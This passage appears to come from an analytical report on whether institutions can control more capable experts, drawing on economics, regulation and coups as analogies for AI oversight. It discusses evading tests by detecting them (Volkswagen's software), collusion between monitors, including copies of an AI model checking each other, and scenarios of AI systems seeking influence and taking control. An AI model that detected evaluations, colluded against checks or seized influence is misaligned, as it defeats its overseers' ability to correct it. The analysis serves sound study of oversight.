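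Yudkowsky attributes the difference to how well each job can be divided among people. Designing an airliner is largely a parallel task, so one team can design the wing while another designs the landing gear. A game of Go is closer to a sequential task, in which each step depends on the one before. Nobody can usefully work out move 40 before the players have made move 39, so extra workers help little.

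Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to be done in sequence and n workers share the rest equally, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, forty workers finish it about eight times as fast as one, and no number of workers can make it more than ten times as fast. If half of it has to be done in sequence, forty workers don't quite double the speed. Institutions gain less than these figures suggest, because the calculation leaves out the time people spend in meetings explaining their work to each other.

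AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, illustrates the point about speed by saying that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute. It also describes a limit unrelated to speed. Ten thousand average physicists trying to come up with general relativity would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. This can't be tested, and Einstein himself needed help with the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann. But the example is plausible, because the hard part was seeing how several puzzles fitted together, and that is hard to divide among people.

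Yudkowsky puts business strategy in the same category as Go. He thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. He gives no data, and it would be hard to collect any, since everyone in a company can remember being right about something. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' survey offered some indirect evidence, saying that a company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. If so, many people outside the company could see a better strategy than the one it was following.

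A company could do at least as well as its best strategist by following her advice, as it could with its best Go player, but it may not know which employee she is. Go players have rankings, and someone who claims to be the best can prove it in an afternoon of games. Strategists have no such test, because a good strategy may take ten years to pay off, and by then other things have changed too. The groups had the same problem with hidden rules, where the best member was right but couldn't show it.

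Yudkowsky lists these weaknesses mainly to argue that firms are poor stand-ins for a superintelligence. They matter here because, if firms are worse at some things than their best employees, then firms employ, and often control, people who are more capable than they are at those things.

### Where the ministry is more capable than the physicist

The institution objection holds for tasks that people can split up and whose results they can check. Designing a complete reactor is one, since it involves fuel, cooling, shielding and electronics, and nobody is expert in all of them. Auditing every invoice the laboratory received last year is another. The ministry will do better than the physicist at such tasks, even without her help, as long as it employs enough other competent people and they don't all make the same mistakes.

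Nobody has shown that an organisation outperforms its best expert at tasks that depend on one person's judgment or insight, and it may well not. Suppose the physicist is to her field what Kasparov was to chess. Her forty colleagues, voting on what to investigate next, may well choose worse than she would. They can't rely on recognising her good ideas either, because it takes years to find out whether an idea about what to investigate was good. If the minister overrules her about this and she obeys, LeCun has an example of a less capable party controlling a more capable one, but only at that task. Hinton could fairly answer that the ministry remains well ahead at most others.

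Breaking the rules takes an ability of its own. To hide an experiment, the physicist needs one consistent story that covers her logbooks, her fuel and her whereabouts, and she has to keep adjusting it as people ask questions. That's a sequential task, and one clever person can be very good at it. Looking for the experiment is mostly a parallel task. One person can count the fuel while another reads the electricity meter and a third talks to the technicians, and none of them has to be as clever as she is. They need to find only one thing that doesn't fit her story, and in the experiments on groups, groups have done best at rejecting stories that don't fit. But somebody on the ministry's side still has to know enough physics to notice the discrepancy.

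## How does an institution control an expert whose work it cannot judge?

Suppose another physicist at the ministry reads the logbooks and accuses the physicist of hiding an experiment, which she denies. The minister can't follow either physicist's reasoning, but he still has to decide what to do.

Max Weber, the German sociologist, argued early in the twentieth century that every ruler has roughly this problem with trained officials. He compared the ruler to a "dilettante" facing an expert, whether the ruler was a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought absolute monarchs were even worse off than constitutional ones, because they learn what is going on only from their officials, while a constitutional king can also hear the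 public criticise those officials. Officials make the problem worse by keeping what they know secret, and they are happy for parliament to be badly informed.

But Weber didn't think experts rule just because their knowledge makes them indispensable. He pointed out that slaves were indispensable wherever free men thought work beneath them, and the slaves were not in charge.

His observation is a problem for the institution objection, because an institution can pool knowledge without the person who decides having it. The ministry's forty physicists may together know more than any one of them, but the minister learns only what they choose to tell him, and each has a career and a favourite project to protect.

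### The right to decide and the last word

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal authority is close to what "authority" has meant so far in this report. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, for example, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

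In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project. The possible projects all seem alike until somebody investigates, and at least one of them is a disaster. The principal finds out which is which with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal knows, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the agent knows, he proposes the one he likes best, and she accepts it, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice might be the disaster. The fraction α says how much of B she can expect from his favourite. If neither knows, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she can expect

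E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose a minister understands 10% of the choices in front of him, a physicist understands 80%, and her favourite project is worth 60% as much to him as his own would be. He then decides for himself 10% of the time and signs her proposal 72% of the time, so she has real authority over most decisions even though he has formal authority over all of them. He gets about 53% of what a fully informed minister would get.

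He could study harder. If he understood half the choices and she worked as hard as before, he would get 74%. But the more he understands, the less often her findings decide anything, so she has less reason to investigate. If her 80% fell to 50%, he would get only 65%. That is still better than 53%, but close supervision reduces the initiative the ministry hired her for.

Adding staff also leaves a minister less time to learn about each person's work. Aghion and Tirole show that such overload shifts real authority to subordinates, and they remark that a country's president actually controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. As a ministry grows, its minister can therefore know less about any given decision, even if the staff together know more.

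The minister can still stop any project he likes. His difficulty is knowing which one to stop.

### What a biased adviser can credibly report

The minister could ask the physicist. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much the minister learns depends on how far their goals differ.

Suppose the right budget for an experiment is between nothing and $100 million, and the minister considers every amount in that range equally likely. The physicist knows the right figure. The minister wants to spend exactly that, but she wants him to spend $5 million more, so her bias, b, is 0.05 on a scale where $100 million is 1. Both judge an error by its square, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. She can say anything without penalty, and he can't check it.

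If he believed whatever figure she gave, she would add $5 million to it. If he expected that and subtracted $5 million, she would add $10 million, and so on. So he cannot believe any exact figure she gives, even though they want nearly the same thing.

A rough answer can be believable. If she can only say "small", "medium" or "large", exaggerating means jumping to a much bigger budget, which may be further from what she wants than the honest answer would get her. Having heard a range, the minister spends the amount in the middle of it. At the border between two ranges, she must like both budgets equally, or she would shift the border by lying. Her ideal at that point is b above the border, so the border plus b must lie exactly halfway between the two budgets. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, and that with N ranges the lowest one has length

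(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

With b = 0.05 and three ranges, the lengths from lowest to highest are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the borders fall at 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth range is impossible, because the lowest would need a negative length. The minister can therefore learn only whether the experiment needs less than $13 million, between $13 million and $47 million, or more than that, and he spends about $7 million, $30 million or $73 million. If the true need is $40 million, the expert would like $45 million. She answers "medium" and gets $30 million, because "large" would bring her $73 million, which is further from what she wants.

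The more biased the physicist is, the less she can tell the minister. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states that four ranges are possible only if the bias is below 1/24, three only below 1/12 and two only below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, she can tell him nothing. If she wants him to spend $25 million too much, which is a bias of 1/4, he should ignore her and spend $50 million.

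The result arises because the minister and the expert want different things and the minister can't check what the expert tells him. It doesn't depend on which of them is cleverer, since a brilliant minister who hadn't seen the data would have the same problem.

Keeping the decision can also lead to larger errors than giving it away. With three ranges, the minister's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $13 million, compared with $29 million without advice. If he let the physicist set the budget herself, he would always be wrong by exactly $5 million. She would prefer that too, and Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that in this version of the model both sides always do better when more information gets through. But a minister who lets her decide is relying on her bias staying at $5 million. If it later grows to $40 million, he can no longer do anything about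 it.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments and reports that people often reveal more than the theory predicts, though they reveal less as interests diverge. The eight AI models tested in the paper mostly gave the true figure plus their bias, which a listener could subtract. The theory leaves out that many people dislike lying, and that a physicist who will be asking for money again next year has a reputation to protect.

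### Asking somebody who wants the opposite

The minister could also ask another of the ministry's physicists. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies a decision maker who hears two experts in turn, each of whom knows the truth and hears what the other says. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing.

In their example, the experts' biases are 2.5% and 11% of the scale, so one wants a budget $2.5 million too large and the other wants one $11 million too large. If the minister listens only to the less biased expert, he can learn which of four ranges the true figure falls in, and his typical error is about $9 million. In the best arrangement they describe in which both experts' advice matters, that error rises to almost $16 million. The first expert can exaggerate a little without fear of correction, because the second also wants a bigger budget.

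So forty physicists who all want a bigger laboratory may tell the minister no more than the most loyal of them would alone. Large groups do much better in Condorcet's arithmetic because his voters make honest mistakes, which cancel out. Krishna and Morgan's experts make no mistakes but slant their advice, and the slant doesn't cancel out if they all slant it the same way. A real ministry has both problems, so a large staff reduces the mistakes but may not reduce the slant.

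Two experts with opposite biases are much more useful. Suppose the physicist wants the minister to spend $25 million too much, so he would learn nothing by asking only her. He also asks a treasury scientist, who knows the true figure but wants to spend less. The treasury scientist speaks first, and the minister follows that advice unless the physicist then names a figure at least $50 million higher, in which case he follows hers.

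If the true need is $30 million, she would like $55 million. When the treasury scientist honestly reports $30 million, her smallest possible objection would bring her $80 million, which is as far from $55 million as $30 million is. She gains nothing by objecting, so she agrees. If he reports $20 million instead, she can object and get $70 million, which she much prefers to $20 million. The treasury scientist tells the truth because he knows that understating the need would lead to a far bigger budget.

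The minister therefore learns the exact figure whenever it is below $50 million, without knowing any physics. Above that the method fails, because the objection would have to name a figure above the maximum budget. It also fails if both experts are extremists, with biases of $50 million or more. In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), the decision maker can learn everything if the experts debate for longer, with a chance for rebuttal.

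Marco Battaglini reached a more optimistic result in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) for decisions with more than one part. Suppose the minister must choose a budget and the thickness of the shielding. The physicist wants too much money but agrees with him about the shielding, while a safety officer wants too much shielding but has no stake in the budget. The minister can ask each of them about the part on which they have no reason to mislead him. Battaglini showed that this works quite generally, even when the experts' biases are large, as long as those biases don't all point the same way. However, he assumed that the experts know the truth exactly, which real experts don't.

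Rulers worked out some ways to control experts long before economists did. Weber describes how princes surrounded themselves with councils of specialists, partly to use each expert as a check on the others. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never attended his ministers' meetings. He had them send written submissions and wrote his decisions in the margins.

Collusion defeats all of these schemes. Wolitzky describes an even simpler one, in which the decision maker asks two advisers the same question and, if their answers differ, does something they both hate. The minister, for example, might cancel the experiment. Neither adviser then dares to exaggerate alone, but if they agree beforehand to add $5 million to their estimates, he sees two matching reports and suspects nothing. Opponents can collude too, if they have something to trade. The treasury scientist might let an inflated budget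 through in return for the physicist's support for a promotion.

The minister therefore needs advisers who want different things and can't easily make deals with each other. Journals hide reviewers' names and companies change their auditors partly to prevent such deals, and people who propose using copies of one AI model to check each other also worry about collusion. The minister can play experts off against each other with very little knowledge of the subject, but needs several people who understand it and some idea of what each of them wants.

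### Controlling work without understanding it

One way for an institution to control an expert without relying on advice is to judge her by her results. A minister who can't follow the design of a reactor can still see whether it produces electricity. Aghion and Tirole list better measurement of performance among the things that give subordinates more real authority. This makes sense, because a minister who can judge the outcome can safely leave the methods to the expert. He still needs enough knowledge to recognise a good outcome. Judging by results works well for bridges but badly for research that takes twenty years to produce anything useful. People also adapt to whatever the institution measures. For example, if a hospital judges its surgeons by how many patients die, they have a reason to turn away the sickest.

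Complaints from outsiders can replace a good deal of inspection. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress could supervise government agencies. It could send out "police patrols", examining a sample of what agencies do to look for problems, or set up "fire alarms", which are rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, object to them and take the agency to court. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because other people then do most of the looking, and that scholars who saw few patrols had mistakenly concluded that Congress was neglecting its job.

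Alarms work because many people are in a position to notice harm. A farmer downstream of the laboratory can notice dead fish without knowing any physics. But people can only raise alarms about harm that someone can see, and the institution still needs some knowledge to tell true alarms from false ones and enough power to act on the true ones.

Institutions also divide duties. One person orders the uranium, another counts it, and a third signs for its removal, so cheating requires an accomplice. Dividing duties takes several people but almost no expertise, since the clerk who counts the fuel only has to count. It fails if those people collude, as with advisers. This is one reason banks make their staff take holidays, when a clerk can't easily keep covering for a colleague.

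An institution can also use pay, dismissal and prosecution. These rest ultimately on force, or on the obedience of the people who apply it, and they work only if somebody detects the offence. If the physicist weighs only the money and would gain $100,000 from a fraud with a 5% chance of getting caught, a fine of less than $2 million won't deter her. If the chance is 50%, a fine of just over $200,000 is enough. The other methods make punishment work better by raising the chance of detection, but without any punishment an expert could mostly ignore the other methods.

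The more easily a ministry can manage without an expert, the more she has to fear from dismissal. Weber thought that monarchs were strong against their officials because ambitious juniors were always waiting for promotion and most officials needed the salary. Only officials with property of their own could afford to defy the king. By the same reasoning, a ministry has far more hold over one of forty physicists who understand a device than over the only person who does.

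None of this requires the ministry to be better at physics than the physicist. The clerk who counts the physicist's fuel couldn't do her job, and neither could the farmer or the judge. Control takes many people and much equipment, as the institution objection implies, but it can require little expert knowledge.

### Homeowners, mothers and dental patients

If institutions control experts in these ways, people who hire an expert on their own should do worse than institutions do. They have nobody to audit the work and no second expert on the payroll, and usually the only way they can punish the expert is to take their business elsewhere. Those who know the field should do better than those who don't.

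Estate agents sometimes sell their own homes, so the work they do for themselves can be compared with the work they do for clients. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) studied nearly 100,000 home sales in the suburbs of Chicago, more than 3,000 of them sales of agents' own homes. The agents' homes sold for about 3.7% more than comparable ones and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

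On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000. The client would keep most of that, but an agent who personally takes home 1.5% of the price would earn only about $170 more for an extra week and a half of work. So she does better by telling the client to take the first decent offer. The client has full authority, since nobody can sell the house without his signature, but he doesn't know whether a better offer is coming. His position is very close to that of the minister who signs whatever the physicist proposes.

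Agents may also own nicer homes in ways that sales records don't capture, or be more patient sellers. That probably explains some of the gap. But Levitt and Syverson found that the gap was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage over their clients, which is harder to explain by differences in home quality.

*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) studies patients who know as much as the expert. It uses birth records from California and Texas to compare mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who weren't. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section, which usually pays the obstetrician more than an ordinary birth. Only about a quarter of the difference came from their choosing different hospitals and obstetricians. Obstetricians had a financial reason to operate at some hospitals but not at others. This incentive made a large difference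 to how often other mothers had caesareans and hardly any to how often the doctors did. The doctors also had better health outcomes.

So a principal acting alone can protect herself if she has the relevant knowledge. She might not have to use it, since an obstetrician who knows his patient is a doctor might not suggest an unnecessary operation.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway, and dentists who had few other patients at the time were more likely to do so. The patient also varied how rich and how well informed he seemed. Dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when he seemed rich, at least when he showed no special knowledge. Seeming well informed did not significantly reduce these recommendations.

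This may be because dentists can tell that a patient who has read about his teeth is not a dentist. The mothers in the other study were protected by actual expertise, while the dental patient only gave signs of it. So the minister shouldn't expect skimming a physics textbook before his meeting to help much.

These studies fit the prediction that a person who is alone and uninformed is in a weak position against an expert. They don't show that an institution would do better, because none of them includes an institution on the client's side. It would be useful to know, for instance, whether a real estate agent sells a bank's houses as carefully as her own.

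### Legislatures under term limits

Term limits come closer to the right experiment because they took knowledge away from legislatures without changing their formal powers. In the early 1990s, 21 US states limited how long people could serve in the state legislature, and in 1996 the limits began forcing experienced members out. A legislature with term limits can still reject the governor's budget or summon an official to explain himself, but its members have less practice at doing so.

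In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002, when term limits had taken effect in 11 of them. They found that governors and state agencies had gained influence over what legislatures did, while committee chairs and party leaders had lost it. The limits had almost no effect on what kind of people won seats, which helps rule out the explanation that less able people had replaced abler ones. The new members seem to have differed from the old ones mainly in having served for less time.

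Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, found a similar pattern in California. Under term limits, the legislature became less likely to change the governor's budget, and its oversight of the executive branch declined significantly. Legislators kept a large professional staff, but the staff's pooled knowledge evidently didn't make up for all of the lost experience. Officeholders themselves still have to know what to ask the staff and which answers to doubt.

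A legislator who must leave in a few years has less reason to learn how the prisons department does its accounts, so part of the decline may come from weaker motivation rather than less knowledge. The national survey also relies on legislators' own impressions of who has influence. Still, two different kinds of evidence indicate that executive-branch experts gained influence when the people supervising them became less experienced.

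### Volkswagen and the exhaust test

Weber thought that officials know best, with one exception. He thought businessmen know more about their own field than the officials who regulate them, because a company loses money when it gets its facts wrong, while an official usually loses nothing. For more than six years, for example, the German carmaker Volkswagen deceived the governments that tested its diesel cars.

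The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had engineers, a laboratory and the right to forbid the sale of any car that failed its tests. But the tests followed a fixed pattern that carmakers knew in advance. Volkswagen's software used signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel to detect when the car was being tested, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including around 590,000 in the United States.

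The EPA judged results rather than methods, which is usually a sensible way to control an expert who knows more than you do. It failed because Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was being tested. Fire alarms, which rely on complaints from the people affected, didn't work either. Nitrogen oxides damage people's lungs, but no driver could have noticed them coming from her own car, and nobody with asthma could have traced an attack to a particular car.

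The discovery came from outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a small team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads with portable equipment. The group expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

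The university team measured the exhaust from Volkswagen's cars outside the test conditions that the software was written to detect. They weren't looking for a fraud, and they didn't need to understand the software. In that respect they resembled the clerk who counts the fuel, although they were skilled engineers with complex equipment.

Regulators needed the power to withhold approval as well as the measurements. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed repair, but California's regulators retested them and found that they still polluted too much. The EPA and California then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it could explain the readings. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a 2016 settlement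 worth up to $14.7 billion. American courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years.

Volkswagen, the expert here, was a company with hundreds of thousands of employees, so the case is a contest between two institutions. The United States is far more capable than Volkswagen at most tasks, but on the matter in dispute, what the engine software did, its regulators knew much less than the company. They were able to regain control without first catching up because Volkswagen could not sell cars in America without permission.

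This is limited comfort, because the discovery owed a lot to luck. Nobody in government had planned the road tests, and the people who paid for them expected the cars to pass. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre had already published road tests in which diesel cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than European law allowed. European regulators did not respond with anything like the American threat to keep cars off the market, and Germany ordered Volkswagen to recall its cars only in October 2015, a few weeks after the EPA made the fraud public.

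## When have advisers, soldiers and other experts taken control?

Volkswagen deceived its regulators for years but never tried to replace them. Some regents, however, have deposed the children they were supposed to protect, and some generals have removed the presidents who appointed them. Such cases became part of the debate about AI in 2019, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong disagreed about whether smarter agents are more dangerous.

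### A child with a fortune

Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who had described how people might lose control gradually. In his story, AI systems get very good at hitting easily measured targets, such as a company's profits or the number of complaints to the police, but much less good at giving people what those targets were meant to represent. Some systems also seek influence, and in the end an automated company might make off with the money.

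In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson replied that this was a principal-agent problem, which economists had studied for decades. If a principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can often get more than the minimum he would accept to do the work. Economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson thinks rents probably grow roughly in step with the value of the work. If an agent produces twice as much, the principal loses about twice as much to rents and missed opportunities, but still gains overall. Christiano's argument, as Hanson read it, required these losses to grow so fast that people ended up far worse off than before, and Hanson knew of no research that supported this.

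He listed the conditions that economists have found make agents harder to manage: agents can hide what they do from each other as well as from the principal, results depend a lot on luck, agents are hard to replace, and they can easily coordinate. Intelligence isn't on the list. Most of the models assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents still get only modest rents.

Hanson then asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who has inherited a fortune or a kingdom and needs people to manage it. He suspected that she would be better off with smarter managers. The gap in ability is much wider here than in the staff example. Swedish members of parliament scored only a little below doctors, but a child is worse than a good steward at nearly everything a steward does. If she can safely employ the cleverest steward in the country, a minister seems to have little reason to worry about a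 physicist.

### The princes and their protectors

Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), lists child monarchs who lost power to the adults around them. It begins with Edward V, who was 12 when he inherited the English throne in 1483. His uncle and protector, Richard, took the crown within three months and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, ruled for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. The Guangxu Emperor of China fits the list less well. He came to the throne as a small boy, but was 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

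Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places with strong institutions, where a steward who steals too much goes to prison. "Agents betray their principals to the utmost—when they can get away with it," he wrote. So Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position. Armstrong left open whether they can, but said that nobody can count on it and that it is a separate question from the one Hanson had raised.

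This is close to the institution objection, since both attribute the child's safety to the courts and constables that protect her. But Armstrong's examples are weak evidence that *smarter* agents are more dangerous. Richard could take the throne from a twelve-year-old without outwitting him, because he had soldiers and the office of protector, and he got enough lords to accept a claim that the boy's parents had never been validly married. A less intelligent uncle with the same soldiers and office might also have taken the throne.

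A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the list has an obvious selection bias, since anyone can find deposed children by looking for them. The test is whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Equal rates would be some evidence that a wide gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't add to the danger. Armstrong replied that he had used children mainly because Hanson had.

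England's boy kings are a very small sample. Six boys under 15 have become king since the Norman Conquest, and only Edward V lost the crown as a boy. Henry III became king at nine, during a civil war in which a French prince held London. His guardian, William Marshal, then about 70, beat the rebels and kept the throne for him. Richard II and Henry VI lost their crowns only as adults.

Six cases are too few to establish a rate, but a king might plausibly be fairly safe from his regent during childhood. The regent already governs then, so he gains little by deposing the king. The regent has more to lose when the king grows up and wants to govern for himself. Cixi, for example, arrested Guangxu just after he had launched a programme of reforms on his own authority.

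Another commenter thought Hanson had answered the wrong question. Hanson asked whether smarter agents are worse on average, while Christiano worried that at least one powerful AI would be dangerous. Smarter agents might do better work in most cases and much more damage in the few that go wrong. A clever steward could then give the child in Hanson's example a better result on average but also a higher chance of losing everything.

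### What the miner can't do

Economists' models show modest losses partly because the agent in them has very few options. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) want AI developers to use these models for teams of AI agents. They illustrate the models with a gold miner who either works hard or shirks, and whose employer can't see which. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 of gold and a one-third chance of finding $500. Shirking reverses those chances.

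If the employer pays a fixed wage, the miner shirks and she can expect $1,000. If she instead pays him $100 whenever he finds the larger amount, he works hard, and she keeps about $1,433 of the $1,500 she can expect him to find, even though she never sees what he does underground. But the miner in this model can't pocket the gold, bribe the foreman or take over the mine, so we can't use the model to learn whether a cleverer miner would do such things, however well the miner in it reasons.

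In 2020 two researchers reviewed the principal-agent literature for lessons about AI and questioned several economists who specialise in contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In most models the two reason equally well, and in others the principal reasons better, as when a firm exploits the mistakes of the people it deals with. Most models also assume that a court will enforce any agreement between the two and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Hanson was therefore right that these models hadn't shown that smarter agents cause more trouble, but hardly any of the models were set up in a way that could have shown this.

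Hanson replied that this complaint applies to any theory, since every theory rests on partly wrong assumptions. That's true, but the missing assumption here is the point in dispute. The researchers also pointed out that rents measure only what an agent gains from the job. If a guard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the murder doesn't count as a rent. Christiano told them he expected ordinary rents, and that the harm would come later, from what AI systems did with the influence they had built up.

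### When the experts are the army

If a physicist defies a ministry, the ministry can call the police, and if the police aren't enough, the government can call the army. But if the army itself defies the government, the government has no stronger force to call on. An army is therefore the clearest case of experts who hold the force that the rest of the institution relies on.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep a list of coups, which they define as illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting leader. They call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. VOA's *Coups in Africa*, which draws on their data, gives 492 attempts worldwide from 1950 to 3 October 2023, of which 245 succeeded. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger and announced that they would substantially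 revise the data within weeks.

That makes the success rate almost exactly half. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Plotters succeeded in about 54% of the coups they launched, but in only 41% of all plots, including the conspiracies.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an army has an even chance of beating its government. Soldiers choose when to rebel, and failure can mean prison or death. *Coups and Regimes*, a self-published manuscript that uses Powell and Thyne's data, sets out the calculation. If success is worth B to a plotter, failure costs him C, and he succeeds with probability p, he should go ahead only if

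p × B > (1 − p) × C

A plotter who wants power exactly as much as he fears prison should wait until his chance of success is better than 50%. If he fears prison three times as much as he wants power, he should wait for 75%. So the success rate may reflect how much risk plotters will accept more than how strong armies are. Attempts are much more common under some kinds of government than others, yet about half succeed under every kind, as one would expect if plotters everywhere wait for similar odds. Plotters tried to seize power in only about 4% of country-years since 1950.

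### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have long worried that the experts they rely on will take control. Machiavelli warned that an able mercenary captain will seek power for himself against his employer's interests, while an incompetent one will ruin his employer by losing wars. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

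McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the usual version has a hole in it. A general who seizes power also inherits the enemy. In their model, the ruler's own defences, such as a palace guard, have strength 1, the army has strength m, and the threat to the country has strength T. If the general is exactly as competent as the ruler, he beats the palace guard with probability m/(m + 1) and the threat with probability m/(m + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him and serving loyally is worth b, but he gets either only if he also defeats the threat. Attempting a coup costs him c. He rebels if

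m/(m + T) × (m/(m + 1) − b) > c

Suppose the army is four times as strong as the palace guard, so the general would beat the guard 80% of the time. Loyal service is worth 0.4 to him, and staging a coup reduces his payoff by 0.1. If the threat is only as strong as the guard, his expected gain from a coup over loyal service is 0.32 before subtracting that 0.1, so he rebels. If the threat is sixteen times as strong as the guard, the gain is 0.08, which is less than 0.1, and he stays loyal because he would probably lose the country soon after seizing it. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can therefore choose an army that will stay loyal, though it may be weaker than she would like. McMahon and Slantchev also cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis.

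The danger returns if the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. Suppose she believes it is sixteen times as strong as her guard and gives him the large army, but he knows it is only twice as strong. For him the left side is now about 0.27, so he rebels. She could instead give him an army only one and a half times as strong as her guard, which would keep him loyal if the threat is small. But if the threat is large, that army has a 9% chance of defeating it instead of 20%. She could ask the general how strong the threat is, but he would like a bigger army either way.

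Much of the harm here thus comes from an information asymmetry, as it did with the physicist's budget. But the general can use what he gets to replace the person who gave it to him, while the physicist could only get too much money for her experiment.

### Do rulers do better with mediocre generals?

Researchers who study dictators have looked at Hanson's question more directly than those who study contracts. In a model by Egorov and Sonin (2011), which McMahon and Slantchev discuss, a ruler appoints a vizier to deal with his enemies. A more competent vizier can better judge how strong the enemy is, and therefore when he would gain by betraying the ruler. The ruler therefore chooses someone less able, but not so incompetent that he would waste money on enemies who pose no danger.

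Hanson said the research hadn't found a case like this, in which a smarter agent is worse for the principal, all else equal. But McMahon and Slantchev don't think rulers should hire this way. They argue that competence costs a ruler nothing, while soldiers and weapons are expensive. She would do better to give an able general a smaller army than to give a loyal but incompetent one a large army that he will squander.

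Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies more because such armies often survive a change of regime intact than because they might stage a coup. Soldiers who expect to keep their jobs under the next government have little reason to die for this one, so they may stay in their barracks while rebels or a crowd bring the dictator down. Any agent whose skills are useful to whoever is in charge would likewise have little reason to protect the current leader, and could let that leader fall without plotting against them.

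Individual ability explains much less. Milton Obote, the president of Uganda, had been to university, while Idi Amin, who commanded his army, had very little schooling. Obote grew afraid of Amin and demoted him. *Coups and Regimes* treats Amin's 1971 coup as self-preservation, because Obote was trying to take away his command. The threat of dismissal gave Amin a reason to strike first because he had soldiers. The same threat keeps a physicist in line because she has none and can only look for another job.

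It isn't clear that Uganda's army was more capable than the rest of the Ugandan state, either. Armies are better than anyone else at fighting, but usually worse at collecting taxes, running hospitals and most other things governments do. In a coup, a body with one decisive advantage can take control of a party that may be better at most tasks. This is a problem for the institution objection, which relies on the institution being the more capable party. It also gives little support to Hinton's generalisation, because the winners needn't be more intelligent.

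### Soldiers against soldiers

An army that acted together would rarely lose to a government that had only its police. But about half of all coup attempts fail, largely because other soldiers oppose them. Plotters have to keep their group small to avoid leaks, so they can't be sure what other units will do. They also struggle to make believable promises, since successful plotters often purge their own allies. A colonel asked to join may find it safer to report the plot and be promoted for doing so.

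Niger shows how much a coup's success depends on which side other soldiers take. In July 2023 members of the presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum, and the head of the guard, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took power, according to Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*. On 29 August 2026 mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and an air base in the capital. PRS Group's *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics* reports that loyal members of the same presidential guard regained control and detained dozens of mutineers, reportedly with Russian help.

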